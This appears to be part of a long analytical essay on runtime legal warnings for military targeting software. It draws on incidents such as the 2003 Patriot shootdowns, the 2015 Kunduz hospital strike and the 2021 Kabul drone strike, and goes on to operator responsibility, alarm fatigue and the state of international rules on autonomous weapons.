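In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria covered missiles worldwide and were too broad for Iraq. The jet's identification transponder had a fault that the crew didn't know about.

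The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the jet's destruction, but that period may include more than the crew's decision. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the crew followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

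A legal check that relied on the same classification would have given no warning here either. A check against friendly flight routes might have worked better, because the Tornado was following the published speed and height for its return.

The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An enforced pause could therefore have saved the jet, even without a message on the screen. But if the target had been a real missile, the same pause could have led to the deaths of the people at the battery.

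Commanders then kept the launchers on standby, so that somebody would have to take another look before a Patriot could fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this failed. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

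A second action is no safeguard if the person taking it doesn't know that it will fire the weapon. People are less likely to make this mistake when they pull the same trigger twice than when they use a separate switch, which would need a label making clear that it fires the weapon.

After the F-18 incident, the US Air Force required its specific approval for every Patriot shot, which resembles a two-key design. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that approval. In his view, the rule effectively took the Patriots out of action, and the army was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

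The incidents also show that many of a good classifier's alarms can be false when enemy missiles are much rarer than friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy missiles during a period with about 41,000 friendly flights. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would label about four friendly aircraft as missiles alongside the nine real ones, nearly a third of the total. The crews had learned to trust the software, and the board recommended giving them more control.

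Hawley quotes an American general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and a runtime warning would arrive during that minute.

### A hospital on the no-strike list

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The official count was 30 dead, but Articles of War's *Through the Drone Looking Glass* gives 42.

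MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to American and NATO commands four days earlier. But according to The Washington Times (2016), the planners left the no-strike list, which included the hospital, out of their plan for retaking the city. General John Campbell (2015) said in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* that the aircraft took off 69 minutes early without the list and that its data link failed in flight. He said the crew moved several miles away because they thought somebody had fired a missile at them. At that distance, the correct coordinates for their target, a Taliban-held building, led their sensors to an open field, so they picked the nearest large building that fitted the description, which was the hospital.

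One minute before firing, the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram Airfield. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates were on it.

Of these incidents, this one makes the best case for a runtime warning. Software can compare coordinates with a no-strike list in a fraction of a second, without any legal judgement. The crew also had reason to heed a warning. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a training case, says they watched the compound for over an hour without seeing anyone who appeared to have a weapon. They repeatedly asked the controller on the ground to confirm the target, and he answered "affirm". They did not know that he couldn't see it. A message such as "Hospital on no-strike list" would have given them a specific question to ask him.

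But the software would have needed the list on board. It would also have had to check where the guns were pointing, because the coordinates from the ground force were for the right building. Looking for a red cross wouldn't have worked, because the crew were using infrared sensors, which don't show colour, and according to the training case, the hospital had no traditionally accepted markings.

The headquarters had much the same role as the superior in a two-key design. It had better information than the crew and received the coordinates a minute before the attack, but its staff believed that soldiers on the ground urgently needed protection. They also had little time to compare coordinates by hand. A second person would have been more useful if software had already found the match.

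A warning during the attack could still have saved people, because the gunship fired for about 29 minutes. MSF reached an American officer by phone 12 minutes after the firing began, and commanders took another 17 minutes to realise what was happening. A later military account quoted by KPBS (2016) differs by about a minute, and MSF maintains that the attack lasted more than an hour.

The US military command for the Middle East (CENTCOM, 2016) reported that the no-strike list is now loaded into aircraft systems before take-off, so that crews depend less on radio links.

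### Eight hours of video in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The military had received intelligence about an attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, and Ahmadi drove one. According to Articles of War, analysts had eight hours of drone video but interpreted Ahmadi's actions that day as confirming their suspicion. The official investigation blamed execution errors and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs.

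A no-strike list would not have helped here, since Ahmadi's car wasn't a protected site. To warn the operator, software would have had to recognise civilians in the video or detect that the evidence against Ahmadi was weak. If children came into view only shortly before the launch, the software would have had to spot them immediately, though there was far more time to question the intelligence about the car.

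More video doesn't necessarily correct a mistake. In January 2009, Israeli forces mistook firewood carried by five men in a drone image for rocket launchers, then attacked a house near Gaza City and killed 21 civilians. Separate software analyzing the same image might have led them to doubt what they saw, although the cadets in the Australian experiment did no better when labels correctly identified a camera.

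Software could also look for contradictions between sources. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos thinks this might have helped him in Afghanistan in 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers and authorised fire on the wrong position. Two Rangers were wounded. But radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all pointed to the same conclusion, so the software would have needed another source, such as the positions of his own men, to find a contradiction.

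### Time to read and time to find out

None of these incidents provides a measurement of how long a legal warning takes to read, but a rough estimate is possible. At about four words a second, a 12-word message takes three seconds. In the chemical plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, checking an alarm took about 8 or 14 seconds. If the second pull adds one or two seconds, the whole response takes 12 to 19 seconds. Noticing the message or arguing about it would take more time.

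| Incident | Time before the final decision | Final window | Information needed for a useful warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | About 4 minutes after the captain learned of the aircraft | Less than 1 minute | The climb, which the ship's system had recorded |
| Tornado | Perhaps 2 minutes | About 1 minute | Friendly flight routes, or a better classifier |
| Kunduz | More than an hour of watching | 1 minute after the crew sent the coordinates | The no-strike list, which was at headquarters |
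| Kabul | 8 hours of video | Unclear | Recognition of civilians, or doubts about the intelligence |

The estimated response would have fit into the final minute on the Vincennes, but the airliner was approaching at about 380 knots and would have come between one and two nautical miles closer while the captain read and checked the message. He was trying to decide before it came much closer than ten miles. Checking the altitude on a console would have taken much less time than finding out who was on board.

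The Kunduz attack shows how long it can take to resolve a disagreement. After MSF's call, commanders needed 17 minutes to establish what was happening, even though the caller knew exactly which building was under attack. A captain with less than a minute would have time to read a warning but not to investigate it, so he would have to choose between his crew and the software based on how much he already trusted each.

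A warning should therefore appear before the first trigger pull whenever possible. Arkin and colleagues show it only when the operator tries to fire, which is almost the last moment it could help. On the Vincennes, software could have compared the F-14 label with the aircraft's climb as soon as the crew entered the label, more than three minutes before the captain fired. At Kunduz, it could have warned the crew soon after they settled on the hospital as the target. The system could still require the second pull at the moment of firing, to check that the operator had dealt with the earlier warning.

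Issuing warnings earlier would also produce more of them, because operators consider many targets that they never fire on. A ship's crew in the Gulf might have received a warning for every airliner on their radar. Designers could reduce the number by holding each warning until the crew labelled the target as hostile.

### Checks before the mission

Some checks take too long for the final minute however early the warning appears. Staff can do these when they plan the mission.

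A large screen on the Vincennes showed the airliner's 20-mile-wide airway as a single line. The captain found it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the airway's centre. Drawing the airway at its full width would have taken the crew no time during the incident. The ship's orders also told the crew to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and General Crist directed his staff to correct that guidance afterwards.

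Planners could have narrowed the Patriots' criteria for identifying missiles to the weapons Iraq had, and taken the batteries' positions into account when they planned the routes for returning aircraft. Nobody can do either in the minute before a supposed missile arrives.

In 2018, Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, argued more broadly for earlier checks. He found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. From 2009, the international force there put more work into planning, including studies of what normal civilian life looked like in an area. Lewis reports that civilian casualties fell with no apparent harm to the missions. Other things also changed during those years, so planning may not have caused the whole decline.

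Earlier checks cannot replace a runtime warning. The planners at Kunduz had chosen a building the Taliban held, but the crew picked the hospital during the flight. A planner who reviewed only the intended target would have found nothing wrong. Planners can make a later warning possible by putting the no-strike list on the aircraft, but the list can be out of date, as the records for the school in Minab were.

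### Weapons with nobody to warn

If a drone loses its radio link, or chooses and attacks targets without waiting for approval, it has no operator to warn when it fires. Its software can still check a shot and block it, but nobody can correct the software if it is wrong.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that ten autonomous drones attacked an area near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. It describes these as probably the first such deaths. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets within an area people had selected. He said of that area that "we know everything will be dead", which suggests that the main legal judgement came before launch, when somebody decided that the area contained no civilians.

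Castellanos-Jankiewicz also cites press reports of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis showed that it flew without a link to an operator and steered itself using a commercial computer chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

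A runtime warning could not have reached anyone in the drone's last seconds. An onboard legal check might not have helped either, because the drone apparently hit the building by accident and had not selected the people beside it as a target. The useful time for a warning was before launch, when software could have alerted the operators that the tanks were at a petrol station in a populated area and prompted them to check whether the station was a military objective.

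In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) measures a weapon's damage potential by how much harm it could do before a person can correct it. An operator who approves each shot can stop a mistake after the first. A weapon firing without an operator might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same software might make the same mistake.

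Designers have to decide in advance what the weapon does with a flagged shot when it cannot reach an operator. Holding fire seems the obvious answer. A military may object that an enemy with a radio jammer could then disable its weapons, but that objection is weaker if only flagged shots need a person's approval. In the running example, a weapon that held fire on every flagged shot while jammed would forgo 49 lawful shots and 18 unlawful ones, and would still take the other 933.

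This assumes that the military already accepts the weapon firing on everything else without human approval. If it wants a person to approve every attack, then a weapon that loses its link must attack only targets that somebody approved beforehand, or not attack at all. While the link still works, the weapon could send the operator a last message, such as "Link weakening, protected sites ahead not checked". The operator could then recall the drone or restrict its targets before it flew on alone.

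### A thousand targets a day

Many AI systems used in war only suggest targets, and people still approve the targets. Those people can be warned, but they may have a very long list to review. On the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, software suggested roughly 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds on average.

The five-second minimum that ARI proposed for autonomous attacks would add little delay. One person could review 1,000 targets at five seconds each in under an hour and a half. At five minutes each, the review would take one person about 83 hours, or four people nearly a day of working around the clock. Five minutes might be enough to compare a building's map entry with a recent satellite image, but not to find an analyst's forgotten note in another database.

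Here, a legal check could save time by showing reviewers which targets to examine. If it flagged 67 of the 1,000 targets, as in the running example, spending half an hour on each would take about 34 hours of work. Reviewers would have time to phone somebody or request a new image, unlike a captain with a minute to decide. They could also leave a flagged target until the next day, unless it was about to move.

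The same arrangement would make the unflagged targets more dangerous. Reviewers would be tempted to approve all 933 in bulk, and in the example these include two unlawful attacks that the software doesn't flag. Commanders could have reviewers give a random sample of unflagged targets the same half-hour review, but a sample of 50 would have only about a one in ten chance of including either of the two. Extra checks on targets with old records would work better, as long as there were few enough of them.

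Alarm fatigue also becomes more likely, because this team would see 67 warnings in a day, most of them false. It would help to divide the warnings among several reviewers and to require reviewers to record what they checked before clearing one. But if commanders still expected 1,000 approvals by midnight, reviewers would have a strong reason to record as little as possible.

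## Who is responsible after a warning is overridden

Reviewers who record as little as possible are protecting themselves, because somebody may later use the record to decide whom to blame. The two-trigger design invites this use. According to Arkin and colleagues, an operator who fires after the warning is "once again confirming responsibility for their action". They require the system to log overrides, but they don't mention whether the log includes the second pull. Nobody else could use the second pull as evidence unless it were logged.

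Arkin and colleagues were answering the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because somebody must be responsible for a possible war crime. Sparrow thought blaming the commander for what the machine did would be unjust to both the commander and the victims. Arkin and colleagues think a system can solve this problem by making responsibility explicit at every step, although they admit it would be naive to expect their advisor to do so completely.

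The argument for the second trigger pull is that firing is the operators' own choice if they understand that the shot would break a rule and have the time and freedom to stop. But operators may lack that understanding, time or freedom.

A second trigger pull shows that a warning was on the screen, but it doesn't show that the operator understood it. The log could help by recording the time between the pulls. Half a second would be too short to read a 12-word message. A gap that short would be evidence that the operator was careless, but also that they didn't know about the violation.

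Time is often short as well, as it was for the captain of the Vincennes.

A log makes it harder to judge whether an operator was free to refuse an order than whether he knew it was unlawful. The military doctrine that Arkin and colleagues cite makes obeying orders a defence, unless the soldier knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. In their Apache scenario, the pilot is told to kill a wounded man. After a warning that named the rule protecting the wounded, he could hardly claim that he didn't know. But he would still have had to refuse in the middle of an attack, and the log would not show how much pressure he was under.

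The argument also depends on the warning being correct. An operator who overrides a false warning and takes a lawful shot has done nothing wrong.

### What a logged warning can prove

War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, which is hard to prove. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the attacker knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard to attacks on civilians in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, accepting recklessness but not negligence.

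Whether an attack is judged a war crime can depend on what the people involved knew. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, the US military disciplined 16 people and accepted that some of them had broken the laws of war, but it did not call the attack a war crime because nobody involved had known that the building was a hospital. That conclusion would have been much harder to defend if the crew had seen the warning "Hospital on no-strike list" and fired five seconds later.

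However, a warning that is usually wrong doesn't give the operator knowledge that the shot is unlawful. In the running example, the chance that a shot is unlawful after a warning is only about one in four. A court that required knowledge would need more evidence, such as what the video showed, while one that accepted recklessness might find it enough that the operator took that risk without looking at the video again.

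Overrides are even weaker evidence of guilt than this suggests. If operators hold fire after 60% of warnings, whether true or false, they override about 27 of the 67 warnings, and about 20 of those shots are lawful. If they can partly tell true warnings from false ones, and heed 80% of the true and 20% of the false, they override about 43, and about 39 of those shots are lawful. A reviewer who presumed that every override by these more discerning operators was a violation would be wrong about nine times in ten.

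The log also needs to show whether the warning concerned the law or only the mission's orders.

### The duty to cancel an attack

The duty of precautions comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. The article places the duty to verify the target on people who plan or decide on an attack, but it doesn't specify who must cancel or suspend one. The duty to cancel or suspend makes most sense if it applies to whoever can still stop the attack, including an operator between two trigger pulls. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards this duty as customary law, which binds every state.

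The duty to cancel also covers targets with special protection, such as hospitals. Whether a warning makes a problem "apparent" depends on what the message contains and how reliable it is. A warning that the aim point matches an entry on a current no-strike list probably makes the problem apparent, unless the operator has a good reason to doubt it. A warning that reads "Possible funeral, 1 in 5" doesn't, but it gives the operator a reason to look at the road if there is time. If the video then shows mourners, the problem has become apparent, and the log and video together would show when. A warning that the mission orders don't require the shot has no bearing on Article 57.

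The duty continues throughout the attack, so a warning that reached the Kunduz gunship after it had started firing could still have required the crew to stop.

### When no warning appeared

A missing warning can help an operator's defence by supporting a claim not to have known, but it doesn't remove the duty to verify the target. In the Galić case, the tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have concluded from the available information. The lack of a warning is only part of that information, so an operator who could see children in a playground can't rely on the software's failure to warn about a school.

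The operator's defence is much stronger if the building looks like any other and the map is wrong. It also depends on what the operator knew about the map. If the display read "Protected sites: not checked", the operator had no reason to treat the lack of a warning as clearance.

It may then be hard to hold anyone criminally responsible. The person who failed to update the map was probably negligent, but negligence is generally not enough for a war crime. Commanders can be liable for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but if the operator made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Military discipline remains possible, and the state is still responsible for what its armed forces do. So the two-trigger design makes responsibility clearest when the software detects the violation, and does little when the software misses it, as the software would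 have in Minab if it had relied on the same outdated records.

### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to the design is that the record may lead people to blame the person with the least control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human in a highly automated system may take the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

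An operator who sees a runtime warning didn't write the rule, draw the map or set the software's sensitivity. Suppose a designer chooses a setting that flags 20% of lawful shots. About 9% of the warnings are correct, and the operator learns to dismiss them. If the operator dismisses a correct warning and people die, the designer's choice contributed to the deaths, but the log shows that the operator ignored a clear warning.

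Arkin and colleagues have a partial reply, because their scheme also makes other people responsible. Whoever adds a constraint must assume responsibility for its wording and its ethical appropriateness before a fielded system can use it. But the acts of acceptance they describe in detail are nearly all the operator's:

| Person | Responsible for | Act of acceptance described |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the rules of engagement | The content of the rules | None specified |
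| Person who translates or adds constraints | An accurate, appropriate machine-readable rule | None specified, beyond testing before use |
| Commander | Approving the missions on offer | Putting a mission on the approved list |
| Operator | Starting the mission, and any override | Clicking through each obligation, typing a name, checking off violations, pulling the trigger again |

The obvious improvement is to also have the author and translator of each constraint sign it, and whoever chose each warning threshold sign that. The log would then store their names with the warning. This would help investigators find the designer who chose the 20% setting, but it wouldn't give the operator any more control.

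Arkin and colleagues quote the philosopher Andreas Matthias on the injustice of blaming people for machines "over which they could not have sufficient control". Matthias was writing about machines that learn, whose behaviour their operators can't predict. Arkin and colleagues answer that their governor uses explicit rules, which people can inspect, and that any changes happen between missions, with an explanation to the operator. This is a good answer for the rules but not for image recognition that learns from examples. An operator can read the rule about cemeteries and still not know why the software has mistaken a vehicle park for a cemetery.

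The operator can still be to blame. The crew in the Kunduz example could have held fire and asked about the hospital. Responsibility can also be shared, so finding that the operator acted wrongly shouldn't end the investigation. Deveraux recommends fixed procedures for reporting and investigating unintended attacks, along with a database of mishaps like the one the US military keeps for aviation safety. If designers could see that operators dismissed 90% of one kind of warning, they could fix the warning. However, operators may be less candid if what they report to the database could end their careers.

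### What people do when they expect an investigation

Arkin and colleagues expected that notifying the authorities would help make an override "a well-considered one", but it could also make operators hold fire to protect themselves. Suppose fear of an investigation leads operators to hold fire after 90% of warnings instead of 60%, without making them any better at spotting false warnings. They would then stop about 16 unlawful shots instead of 11, but also about 44 lawful ones instead of 29. Some people would welcome that trade, though soldiers waiting for covering fire might not.

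Reviewing a sample of the shots operators declined, as well as those they took, would reduce this pressure. An operator who let an armed group go because of an obviously false warning would have to explain that decision too.

Commanders have a different incentive, because a log that shows what an operator knew may also show what the commander knew about the pattern of overrides. The easiest way to avoid both records is to switch the warnings off, which the active flag on each constraint makes simple. A commander might also have an honest reason to do this, such as a warning that is nearly always false. The system should therefore record who switched off a constraint, when and why, and operators should be able to see that it is off.

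The people who write the constraints may add too many warnings, because investigators might blame them for a missing rule but probably not for an unnecessary warning. The operators then have to deal with the false alarms.

None of the experiments described so far measured these effects in people operating weapons. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the war with Iran, but that doesn't show they did so to avoid blame. Testing the effect on operators would be fairly easy. Researchers could give two groups the same simulated attacks and warnings, tell one group that a military lawyer would read every override, and compare how many lawful and unlawful shots each group took. The effect on commanders would be harder to test, because they would know the researchers were watching.

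### What current rules ask for

No current American or international rule described here requires a warning before a weapon fires. The closest American requirements are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires the interface to make clear which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will. It also requires the technology and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", which is a reasonable basis for keeping a log. The directive doesn't mention automation bias by name.

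Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. At the second stage, they check that the interface is understandable and that tests have shown it lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. A weapon that only attacks targets an operator has selected doesn't need this review, though the interface rules still apply. Many weapons suited to a two-trigger warning are exempt for this reason, so senior officials might not check how the warning works.

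These rules may be about to change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update, which was due by 3 September. According to CSIS, the memorandum places accountability at every level of command and requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems. A week after it appeared, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how the Department would limit the risks of any revision that curtailed operators' judgement over the use of force. As of early December, no news outlet had reported a reissued directive, but the Department may have completed one without announcing it.

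The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it leaves the content of the training to each state. A little knowledge of AI was associated with more automation bias in one large survey, so a short course might satisfy the declaration without reducing the bias.

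Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the text under negotiation has called for measures against automation bias. That wording could cover training, interface design, requiring a second trigger pull, or even removing a warning that operators trusted too much.

The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked the mandate, because the 128 member states decide by consensus. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and states will then decide whether it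 is binding.

The wording became weaker during the final night. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes a proposal at about two in the morning to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The outcome does not commit the experts to keeping the language on automation bias.

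Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover people who approve targets suggested by software. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), the security researcher Jean-Marc Rickli called the Geneva talks' scope "very narrow" because they leave out much of the AI used to generate targets. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement instead of rubber-stamping the machine's recommendations. The 2023 directive leaves that question to the officials who decide what counts as an "appropriate" level of judgement.
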